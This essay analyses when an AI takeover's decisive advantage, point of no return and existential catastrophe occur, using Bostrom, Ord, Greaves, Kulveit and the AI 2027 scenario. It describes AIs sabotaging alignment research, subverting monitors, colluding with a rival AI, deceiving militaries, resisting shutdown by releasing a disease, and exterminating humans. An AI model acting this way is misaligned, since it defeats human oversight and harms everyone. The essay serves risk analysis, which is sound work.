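A leading AI project may find it hard to stay ahead, because rivals can copy its ideas. Bostrom examined six technologies from the US-Soviet rivalry, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and found that the slower country lagged by one month to five years. A lag of that size could be decisive if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Pimpale expects large language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent because they require lengthy training, and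 so considers a decisive lead less likely than it seemed when Bostrom wrote.

A short lead can still be decisive if progress speeds up. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to an AI that contributes most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months from the point where its own progress would accelerate.

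An AI with superior intelligence might also be slow to gain power. Pimpale summarises critics who argue that a new weapon needs energy, materials and physical experiments, and that armed forces then have to make it work with everything else they use. More broadly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). Until people give AIs control of factories, weapons and money, a power-seeking AI has to obtain them itself.

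In Katja Grace's reading group in 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still command fewer resources than the world's armed forces. Even a ten-thousandfold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. A firm that became dominant economically would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. Christiano thought a decisive advantage would require a very fast change, especially one that surprised most of the world. The largest AI companies now invest many billions of dollars in data centres, so they would need a smaller increase in productivity than his hypothetical team.

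Some of the disagreement is about how much intelligence can achieve. Adler reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that it could cause human extinction, partly because he does not think being so intelligent makes such a difference. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees with them that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but says they needed to defend some of their other assumptions properly.

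Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects to the idea of a single gap between before and after. In the LessWrong discussion, he predicted a long series of models with gradually increasing ability. If some of them secretly pursued their own goals, people would see increasingly large failures well before any model could take over. Kokotajlo replied that progress could be continuous and still very fast. He did not expect people to catch an AI taking over its own company's data centres, and learn from it, before one took over the world.

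Yet Barak also agreed that AIs may eventually be so deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure that they could cause damage up to human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. In Carlsmith's terms, that is a short-term correlation advantage. Barak hopes that researchers will have strong ways to measure and monitor the risk by then.

Competition and leaks make it less likely that one AI will outgrow everyone else and gain a unilateral advantage, but they offer much less protection against AIs that could win together. If many companies run powerful AIs and use them to keep one another's systems in check, AIs may collectively hold most of the power. Slow adoption delays both kinds of advantage, but only until people have handed over enough control.

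## How to decide when the catastrophe has happened

An AI able to seize control might do so and leave daily life much as it was. The takeover would happen on a particular date, but the date of the existential catastrophe would depend on how people define that term.

Suppose AIs take control of the world in year 0 and nobody can ever take it back. For ten years they treat people well, and most enjoy their lives. In year 10 the AIs put the world's farmland to another use, and humans die out. The AIs feel nothing, and they never create any beings that do. Depending on the definition, the catastrophe happens in year 0, in year 10, or before the takeover.

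### Extinction

If "existential catastrophe" means only human extinction, the catastrophe happens in year 10. Writers disagree about how common this meaning is. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that people use "existential risk" more often for extinction than in Bostrom's wider sense. But Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one scholar who restricts the term to extinction.

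The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that even this definition needs some repair. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction should count. It also need not be a disaster if people evolve into another species or move to other planets. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. By this definition, AIs that replaced humanity might not cause a catastrophe, because they might be sentient themselves. The AIs in the example are not sentient, so the catastrophe still happens in year 10.

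The extinction definition gives a clear date, but that date can come long after the worst of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano eruption prevents farming for decades and the last people die. They would rather say the catastrophe happened when the regime began than when the volcano erupted, because once the regime was in place, it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

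### Lost potential

Bostrom's definition covers the regime because it includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explains that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, with or without people in them. Under both definitions, the catastrophe in the example happens in year 0, because nobody can prevent the extinction after that, even though the ten good years have only just begun.

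An existential catastrophe may not look like a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but may already have lost much of the life he or she could have had. Ord would similarly count a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe if humanity could otherwise have gone far beyond its present state.

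As in the asteroid case, Ord's definition might put the loss before the takeover, at the point of no return. But the loss coincides with the point of no return only if that point is defined for humanity as a whole and the required chance of success is close to zero. A single safety team can pass its own point of no return while humanity still has its potential.

"Potential" is also hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as it was before, but the dictatorship still seems to be an existential catastrophe. "Potential" could instead mean how well things would go if humanity always took the best course of action. This would exclude many of the disasters that worry people, because they would happen precisely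 when humanity acted badly. Greaves concludes that a workable definition has to include how likely each future is, which makes potential equivalent to expected value.

### A fall in expected value

Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. Greaves measures that fraction against what humanity would lose if it immediately but painlessly went extinct. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X immediate extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

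E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]).

The threshold α is somewhat arbitrary, and Greaves considers both 50% and 90% reasonable. The formula assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some philosophers dispute this and would need a different benchmark.

Suppose a long, good future is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. Just before year 0, humanity has a 60% chance of the good future and will otherwise die out soon, so the expected value is about 60. In year 0 the AIs gain unbreakable control, and only ten good years remain, worth perhaps a thousandth of a point. Nearly all of the expected value is lost in year 0, so the catastrophe happens then.

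This definition allows more than one catastrophe. Suppose that in year −2 humanity missed its last good opportunity to prevent the takeover, and its chance of a good future fell from 60% to 3%. Humanity then lost 95% of the expected value in year −2 and almost all of the rest in year 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise count two catastrophes if people fall under a regime with a slight hope of escape and later lose that hope. They argue that Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether the first one counts, because the loss might not be permanent.

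The date also depends on which kind of probability is used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone believes. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports. If people in year 0 have excellent but misleading evidence that the AIs will look after humanity forever, then on that evidence the takeover lowers expected value only slightly, and the catastrophe doesn't happen until year 10.

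The table gives the date in each version of the example. In the first two versions, people's evidence matches the real chances.

| Definition | Original example | Last good opportunity missed in year −2 | Misleading evidence that the AIs are benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Permanent and drastic loss of potential (Bostrom) | Year 0 | Year 0, or arguably year −2 | Year 0 |
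| Destruction of potential, even if a remote chance remains (Ord) | Year 0 | Year −2 | Year 0 |
| Fall in expected value, using objective probabilities | Year 0 | Year −2 and year 0 | Year 0 |
| Fall in expected value, using probabilities based on evidence | Year 0 | Year −2 and year 0 | Year 10 |

### Can bad news be a catastrophe?

If a catastrophe is a fall in expected value, learning terrible news might seem to be one. Greaves tests this with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it until they discover that they can't.

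Suppose that, on the evidence people have before the discovery, they have an 80% chance of overthrowing the regime. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, the expected value is 80 before the discovery and 0 after it. If "given C" in the formula means ordinary conditional probability, the discovery is an existential catastrophe, even though it has changed nothing about the regime.

Greaves prefers to treat the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe that has already happened. She therefore replaces conditional probability with "counterfactual imaging", which evaluates an event by what it would cause rather than what it would reveal. Finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the expected value stays at 80. Using objective probabilities leads to the same conclusion, because the real chance of recovery had already collapsed when the regime locked in its power.

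News can still count as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss. For example, if a hidden AI would attack as soon as people found it, the discovery could be an existential catastrophe even on Greaves's preferred definition.

If researchers discovered in 2031 that AIs had gained permanent control in 2029, the catastrophe would therefore belong in 2029. To show this with the formula, they would have to use the evidence people had before the takeover. Their evidence in 2031 already includes the takeover, so the formula would show no drop in expected value. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes" and compares it to a familiar puzzle about how evidence scientists already have can support a new theory.

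### Takeovers that might not be catastrophes

An AI takeover is an existential catastrophe only if what follows is bad enough. In the argument Vold and Harris set out for AI as an existential threat, the loss of control comes about halfway through. Their first premises are that people could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and might then be unable to control it. To get from there to an existential threat, they also need the premises that an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals and that AIs with very different goals are likely to adopt similar subgoals that harm people. Even then, they conclude only that such an AI is possible and don't estimate how likely it is.

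Someone can accept the first half of the argument and reject the second, because the AIs might care about people enough to give them long, healthy and interesting lives. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would die, and Carlsmith thinks permanent disempowerment would very probably be an existential catastrophe. Christiano gives substantial odds to takeovers that most people survive, although survival doesn't guarantee a good future.

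People could also disagree about whether a future was good. Suppose the AIs let billions of people live well on Earth but keep the rest of the galaxy for themselves. If the AIs do nothing valuable with it, Bostrom and Ord could say humanity has lost most of its potential. If they fill it with flourishing sentient beings, the outcome may not be a catastrophe from Greaves's impartial point of view. But someone who thinks a good future requires people to govern themselves could still call it one, because humans would be permanently disempowered.

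A takeover might also be temporary. Ten years of AI rule would be endurable in Bostrom's sense if humanity then regained control and recovered. On the expected-value definition, the takeover could still have been an existential catastrophe if recovery was very unlikely at the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Greaves finds this description natural because it explains why people should have tried so hard to prevent a takeover that did much less harm than they had reason to expect.

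### Knowing that a loss is permanent

Greaves includes permanence in her definition to exclude cases like a sadist creating an astronomical number of people this century and torturing them all. The suffering could outweigh everything good likely to happen afterwards, but the world would return to normal once it ended.

Whether a loss is permanent depends on the whole future, and people who have just lived through a takeover have seen almost none of it. Greaves considers a definition based on the value humanity actually loses, rather than on expected value. Under that definition, nobody could be sure that a takeover was an existential catastrophe while there was any chance of reversing it. In the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, an observer could be only about 99% confident that a catastrophe had happened.

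It matters a great deal whether that 1% is the chance of ever escaping or the chance of escaping in any one year. If people have a 1% chance of regaining control each year, they have about a 50% chance of doing so within 69 years and a 99% chance within 500. AI rule could therefore last several lifetimes without being permanent. Someone living under it would find it hard to tell a 1% chance each year from no chance at all, since decades could pass without a successful revolt in either case.

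The AIs may also hide how strong their position is. People might keep hoping for an impossible recovery, as they do in "Secret lock-in", or give up because the AIs have convinced them that resistance is hopeless when it isn't. In the original example, a visitor in year 9 would find healthy, contented people and no sign that the AIs were about to take their farmland. To know that the catastrophe had already happened, the visitor would need to know what the AIs intended and whether anyone could still stop them.

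## Which of the three comes first

For any one catastrophe, the point of no return cannot come after the damage is done. The definitions don't otherwise determine the order, so a decisive strategic advantage can come before the point of no return, at the same time, after it, or not at all.

### When two thresholds coincide

The simplest case is a contest between one AI and humanity in which one side must win and both always make their best move. Chess endings work like this if a draw counts as a success for the defender. Computers have calculated the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces. White gains a forced win when Black misses the last saving move, though checkmate may still be hundreds of moves away.

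A small model extends this to contests that involve luck or hidden information. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let V be the AI's probability of winning if it starts trying now and both sides then play as well as possible. Since one side must win, humanity's best chance is 1 − V. (This step relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.) Choose a level b, such as 0.9. The AI has a decisive strategic advantage when

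V ≥ b,

and humanity has passed the point of no return when

1 − V ≤ 1 − b.

These two conditions are equivalent, so they are met on the same date. Humanity's best chance falls to 10% when the AI's chance reaches 90%.

The decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return coincide only if the same threshold b is used for both. The AI in the earlier example had a 10% chance of success at the start of 2029, and its odds doubled every six months. A forecaster who calls a 50% chance decisive will date the advantage to August 2030. If the same forecaster considers it too late only when humanity's best chance has fallen to 10%, the point of no return comes in about March 2032. The 19-month gap comes entirely from the choice of percentages.

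"Trying" also has to include patient plans. A chess player can have a forced win in 40 moves without threatening anything yet. An AI that needs ten years to build its industry may already have a 90% chance of winning eventually, even though it would lose a fight tomorrow. Someone who counts only an immediate attack will date the decisive strategic advantage later and so put the point of no return first.

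If both sides played perfectly, V would change only through luck. Building a more capable AI is a human move, so when V rises steadily, people are making moves that reduce their chances of staying in control, perhaps because those moves make money or because their rivals are making them too.

### If the AI does not try

An AI that could take over might not want to. Suppose an AI would have a 95% chance of succeeding if it tried, but has only a 20% chance of ever trying. The chance of a takeover is then 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, which leaves people an 81% chance of keeping control. The AI has a decisive strategic advantage, but people have not passed the point of no return if an 81% chance is good enough for them.

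People could use the extra time to study the AI's goals, retrain it or strengthen their defences, but a misaligned AI might respond to any of these by trying to take over at once. If an attempt at retraining raised the chance of this from 20% to 80%, people's chance of keeping control would drop from 81% to 24%. They would do better to leave the AI alone, though they would then have no way to improve their odds. On the relative definition, which measures influence, the point of no return came when the AI gained its advantage, provided that a 19% risk of takeover is high enough to matter.

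Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems might soon seize vast power does not show that humans would lose theirs.

### If people do not make their best moves

A club player who reaches a drawn position against a strong chess program will usually lose, even though perfect play would hold the draw. So whether the program has a winning advantage depends on whether its opponent is the club player or a perfect player.

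The same goes for AI. A forecaster might measure an AI's strength against a perfectly united humanity but date the point of no return by what real governments are likely to do. The point of no return will then tend to come first, simply because the forecaster assumed a different opponent for each date.

Even when both dates assume the same opponents, a small group can pass its point of no return before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the world's governments would have a 90% chance of preventing a takeover if they restricted AI this year, and campaigners have a 10% chance of persuading them in time. The campaigners' plan then has a 9% chance of working. If a group passes its point of no return when its chance of preventing a takeover falls below 10%, the campaigners have passed theirs, although the governments have not and no AI has a decisive strategic advantage yet. The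 thresholds come in the same order in Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI earns too much money for anyone to restrain it.

### When nobody has to win

People can also lose control of their future without any AI winning it. If D is the chance of this outcome and V is the chance that an AI wins control, humanity's best chance of keeping control is 1 − V − D. When V is 10% and D is 80%, that chance is only 10%, the same as against an AI that was 90% likely to win, even though no AI in this example is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

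The best-known account of how this could happen is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues. It starts from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People who can withhold their labour or obedience have some influence even where they have no vote.

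In the simplest version of the argument, the economy changes first. AI becomes more capable than human experts across many connected kinds of work, and firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. People lose their wages and their part in economic decisions, because a company that waits for a human manager to check everything is slower than its competitors.

Meanwhile, AI systems produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to, and this content can exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In the past, ideas that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out, and societies that adopted them fell behind. That check disappears once the economy no longer needs human labour.

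Governments then have less reason to listen to their citizens. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies doesn't need a workforce to tax, and one with automated police and armed forces doesn't need people who might refuse an order. AI may also draft the laws and run the agencies. Such a state could be very efficient and still stop responding to voters.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Automated companies lobby for laws that favour automation, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue agree to them. AI-made culture helps people see the handover as progress. Citizens who object can no longer threaten to strike, and they may find it harder to organise because the state can influence what they believe.

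Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be global and permanent. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have less say than AI systems do, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer get the resources they need. Keeping billions of people alive takes a great deal of land and energy, and if nothing requires the economy to use them for that purpose, humanity could eventually die out. Kulveit and his co-authors concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this, and they argue that making each AI do what its designers intended would not be enough.

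Unlike Carlsmith's long-term correlation case, this scenario doesn't require any AI to seek power at any stage. By the end, AIs might run so much of the world that they could take over if they all tried, but people would have lost control whether or not they tried.

### Collapse after many small harms

Gradual disempowerment could leave a working economy that no longer serves people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow path, which ends in collapse. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

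She draws the smaller disruptions from a list of harms that researchers usually treat as separate from existential risk. AI systems manipulate people and spread false information, for example, which damages trust in institutions. Attackers use AI against computer networks, and automation puts people out of work. A government might manage any one of these alone, but it could struggle if a cyberattack cut off the power when unemployment was already high and few people believed official announcements.

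Low error rates don't rule this out. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give the probability that at least one of N independent actions causes an irreversible loss as

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the probability for each action. With p at one in a million, a million actions bring the total to about 63%. The formula assumes that the chance stays the same for every action. On Kasirzadeh's hypothesis it would rise as society became more fragile.

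The point of no return on this path comes when nobody can restore enough resilience before a shock arrives. The shock may be modest and come years later, like the supervolcano in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify the critical threshold of fragility, so her hypothesis gives the order of events but no way to date them. She suggests using historical precedents, expert opinion and continual monitoring to set the threshold.

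### Which threshold does "loss of control" mean?

Either of these slow paths could count as a loss of control, but the phrase may refer to any stage of them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several official and academic definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A laboratory that couldn't stop one of its models for an afternoon would fit that description. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". This is closer to a point of no return, although people might still find a path that wasn't clear at first.

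The same survey reports a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it properly. Only the active kind resembles a contest between the AI and its overseers. Barrett and colleagues also note that most writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, while some count it as a harm in itself. On the first view, a catastrophe might come later or not at all, so the date when control is lost should not be treated as the date of a catastrophe.

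*Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses on people rather than the machine, and defines control as their ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Power over a tool is not enough for this, just as a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. Nor is it strictly necessary, since people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI.

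By this definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. The paper lists four requirements for control: people must be able to set and change goals; they must have a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening; they must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and the parts of the system must not work against each other. A government whose statistics no longer describe its economy has lost part of the second requirement, even if every official is still in place. Control also varies by group and by level. A town might lose control of its water supply while its country can still repair it.

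Shu and Wei give a more mathematical test. For each person, institution or AI system, they multiply four numbers: how fast it makes decisions, how much each decision matters, how widely each takes effect, and what fraction of its decisions take effect without anyone having a real chance to reverse them. In their scheme, control passes to an AI when its score exceeds that of every human institution and it has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

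For example, a committee that makes ten final decisions a day, each with an impact of 100, scores 1,000. An AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, scores 500 if 5% of them escape proper review. If the reviewers fall behind and 20% escape it, the AI scores 2,000 and overtakes the committee without becoming more intelligent or more hostile.

This result follows almost directly from how Shu and Wei define control, so it describes a transfer of control but gives little reason to expect one. It also doesn't establish whether the committee could regain its authority by hiring more reviewers.

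*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment so that it applies only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily losing control does not meet this definition. The point of no return comes when the means of recovery disappear, which could be long after people lose most of their influence, and they might be numerous and prosperous throughout.

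### Can people correct a slow loss?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of Kulveit's paper, argues for postponing work on gradual disempowerment because a process that takes decades gives people time to notice it. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, the critic says, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be fighting back. A gradual problem, by contrast, would be easier to understand once it had begun, and people could use advanced AI to help solve it.

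A slow loss of human influence helps only if people become alarmed early enough. Suppose human influence shrinks by 10% a year, the public becomes alarmed when half of that influence is gone, and people need 30% of their original influence to reverse the trend. Alarm comes after about six and a half years, and reversal becomes impossible after about eleven and a half. A six-year reform that starts when people become alarmed would come too late. If influence shrank by 5% a year instead, people would have about ten years after the alarm, and the same reform would finish in time.

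The alarm may never come. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control could go unnoticed until people have ceded authority. It notes that Kulveit and his co-authors made finding the tipping points a research priority. Until someone finds them, nobody can show whether the alarm will come in time.

The influence people need for a reversal may also grow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time institutions bypass people, those people lose some of the expertise and standing they need to contest the next decision. Eventually they may still have votes and formal authority but be unable to challenge the AI systems' decisions. For instance, doctors who stopped making diagnoses 20 years ago couldn't easily take over from a diagnostic system that had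 gone wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The societies that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled, so they may organise more effectively. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

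These examples are good evidence that people will resist but weaker evidence that they will succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and his co-authors also assume that automated security forces could contain a revolt, and no nineteenth-century government had such forces. Still, Jedlička's objection makes it hard to treat the slide as irreversible from the start.

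### Who would still own the machines?

Another dispute is whether everyone would lose power or only most people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to their owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs could push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud for the 80,000 Hours podcast, also raised the point that if people own and operate all the AIs, the profits belong to people.

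Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, and his argument is that the state may stop serving its citizens. He added that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, as its predecessors did in the Middle Ages, but the king now has very little say in how the government spends it.

Another participant thought this history supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings lost power visibly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. That looks much more like a conventional takeover, in which AI gains a decisive advantage at some point.

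The critic also doubts that the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power, because there are only a few dozen of them and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century before their AIs take over. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

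While trying to build the best case for Kulveit's view, the critic identified another obstacle. To trust a treaty, one country's AI would have to inspect another country's AI, and the second country might refuse because it couldn't verify the inspector. The critic found the resulting story coherent but still guessed that all people losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

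That estimate is a personal judgement, and most people can take little comfort from it. If a few dozen owners keep control and everybody else permanently loses it, they have passed a point of no return even though there may be no AI takeover.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigibility would solve the problem, since people could correct their AIs whenever they disliked where things were heading. Corrigibility would preserve one means of recovery, but Duvenaud argues that competition can drive a race to the bottom even if each AI is perfectly aligned with its owner. A company that orders its AIs to slow down loses customers to companies that don't. Every owner might have a working off switch and still be unwilling to use it alone, so people would also need some way to act together.

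### Disaster without takeover

A war between an AI and humanity could destroy both, so an AI could cause an existential catastrophe without ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it might release an engineered disease to stop its developers from shutting it down. If the disease killed the people who run the power stations and chip factories, the AI's own computers would fail soon afterwards.

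An AI might do this because it overestimated its ability to manage without people, or because it didn't care whether it survived. As with Sotala's major strategic advantage, it could have this power years before it could win. The point of no return might come only days before the deaths for people trying to stop the attack once it starts, but it would come earlier for people who could have kept the AI from getting the means to make the disease.

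### Takeover without disaster

An AI could also gain a decisive advantage without causing an existential catastrophe, because it might never use the advantage, or might take control and govern well. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Bales distinguishes three ways people might lose power to AIs. The AIs could dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen without the other two, and people might then live very well in a future they no longer determine.

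Matthew Barnett, commenting on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post, asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regard that as a disaster. The comparison is less reassuring for anyone who might be on the losing side, because AIs might not share human needs. Former aristocrats lived on in societies run by other humans, who needed the same food and air and had good reason to protect property and life.

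### What each order implies for when to act

In the table, the point of no return is humanity's, except in the third row, where it is the campaigners'.

| Order | Example | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage and point of no return together, then catastrophe | One AI and humanity each play their best in a contest that one side must win | Before any AI could win, including by a slow plan |
| Advantage, then point of no return, then catastrophe | An AI that could win cooperates for several years before turning against people | Preferably before the advantage, because later work succeeds only if the AI doesn't resist it |
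| Point of no return, then advantage, then catastrophe | Campaigners can't persuade governments to restrain AIs that are still too weak to win | Before AIs look dangerous, while political opposition is still weak |
| Point of no return, then catastrophe, with no advantage needed | People lose influence gradually, or many small harms leave society unable to survive a shock | While people can still organise, and can run essential services without AI |
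| Point of no return shortly before catastrophe, with no advantage | An AI's attack also destroys the AI | Before an AI can cause destruction on that scale, which may be well before it could win |
| Advantage, but no catastrophe | An AI never tries to take over, or takes over and governs well | Before the advantage, because nobody can be sure in advance that the AI will behave this way |

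## Finding the three moments in takeover scenarios

A forecast usually gives one date, but a story told month by month has enough detail for a reader to place all three thresholds. The best-known such story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its five writers, also brought the point of no return into discussions of AI timelines. The five drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, misaligned AIs take over and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

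### The race ending, month by month

In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more reliably than honesty, so it has come to care about AI research and its own influence, and hardly at all about people. It secretly does poor work on any alignment research that might expose it. The safety team gets suspicious because copies do better on some alignment tasks after random noise disturbs their workings, which makes sense if the noise is interfering with sabotage. The team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor.

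A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. OpenBrain could lose its lead if it stops using Agent-4, since its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The two endings split at this vote. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could plausibly launch a coup at once, but the humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it keeps gathering influence, mostly within the rules. The narrator later calls that December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

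By mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computers and has subverted the system that monitors it. It makes a secret bargain with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and each AI persuades its own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. The arms race fills special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Its makers tell the public that its goal is to help both countries flourish, but it serves the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

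### Placing the thresholds

The narrator's remark about December 2027 is a claim about humanity's point of no return, defined here as the loss of any plausible chance of success. Others in the story run out of options sooner. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American competitors push for regulations to slow it down, but by then the President backs the company. The safety team loses its best chance in the October vote, though according to the notes to *AI 2027* its members keep looking for ways to catch misalignment. The President still has an option in November, when China's leader, frightened by the evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The President turns him down because America is winning.

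The decisive strategic advantage is harder to date. In December 2027 Agent-5 might win or lose an open fight. According to the notes, humans still have greater physical capabilities and access to nuclear weapons, and they might be able to stop it permanently. Agent-5 has little to lose by waiting, because starting to colonise space a few years later would only very slightly reduce how much it could eventually reach.

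Agent-5 also still needs people. In 2028 many workers who have lost their jobs move to the economic zones, where it uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and they grow faster because they can trade with the human economy. By late 2029 only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robots, and everyone knows that if the AIs turned on people, the AIs would completely overpower them. The story doesn't give a month in which the AIs stop depending on human labour, but 2029 fits best.

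| Date in the race ending | What happens | Which threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep Agent-4 | Point of no return for the safety team, or close to it |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down | Point of no return for humanity |
| 2028 | AIs control the computers and gain military roles, but still use human labour | None clearly, though the AIs' chance of winning a fight keeps rising |
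| Late 2029 | People would lose any fight with the AIs | Secure decisive strategic advantage |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | Existential catastrophe, if this means extinction |

The AIs become certain of winning by force almost two years after the point of no return, and the deaths come about two and a half years after that point.

This order depends on counting only an open attack. If a patient plan also counts as a decisive strategic advantage, the advantage and the point of no return arrive together, because Agent-5's plan is already very likely to work at the start of 2028. It is also unclear at first whether Agent-5 holds the advantage alone. It needs an understanding with DeepCent's AI during 2028, so the two may share what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage. The advantage becomes unilateral once Consensus-1 replaces them.

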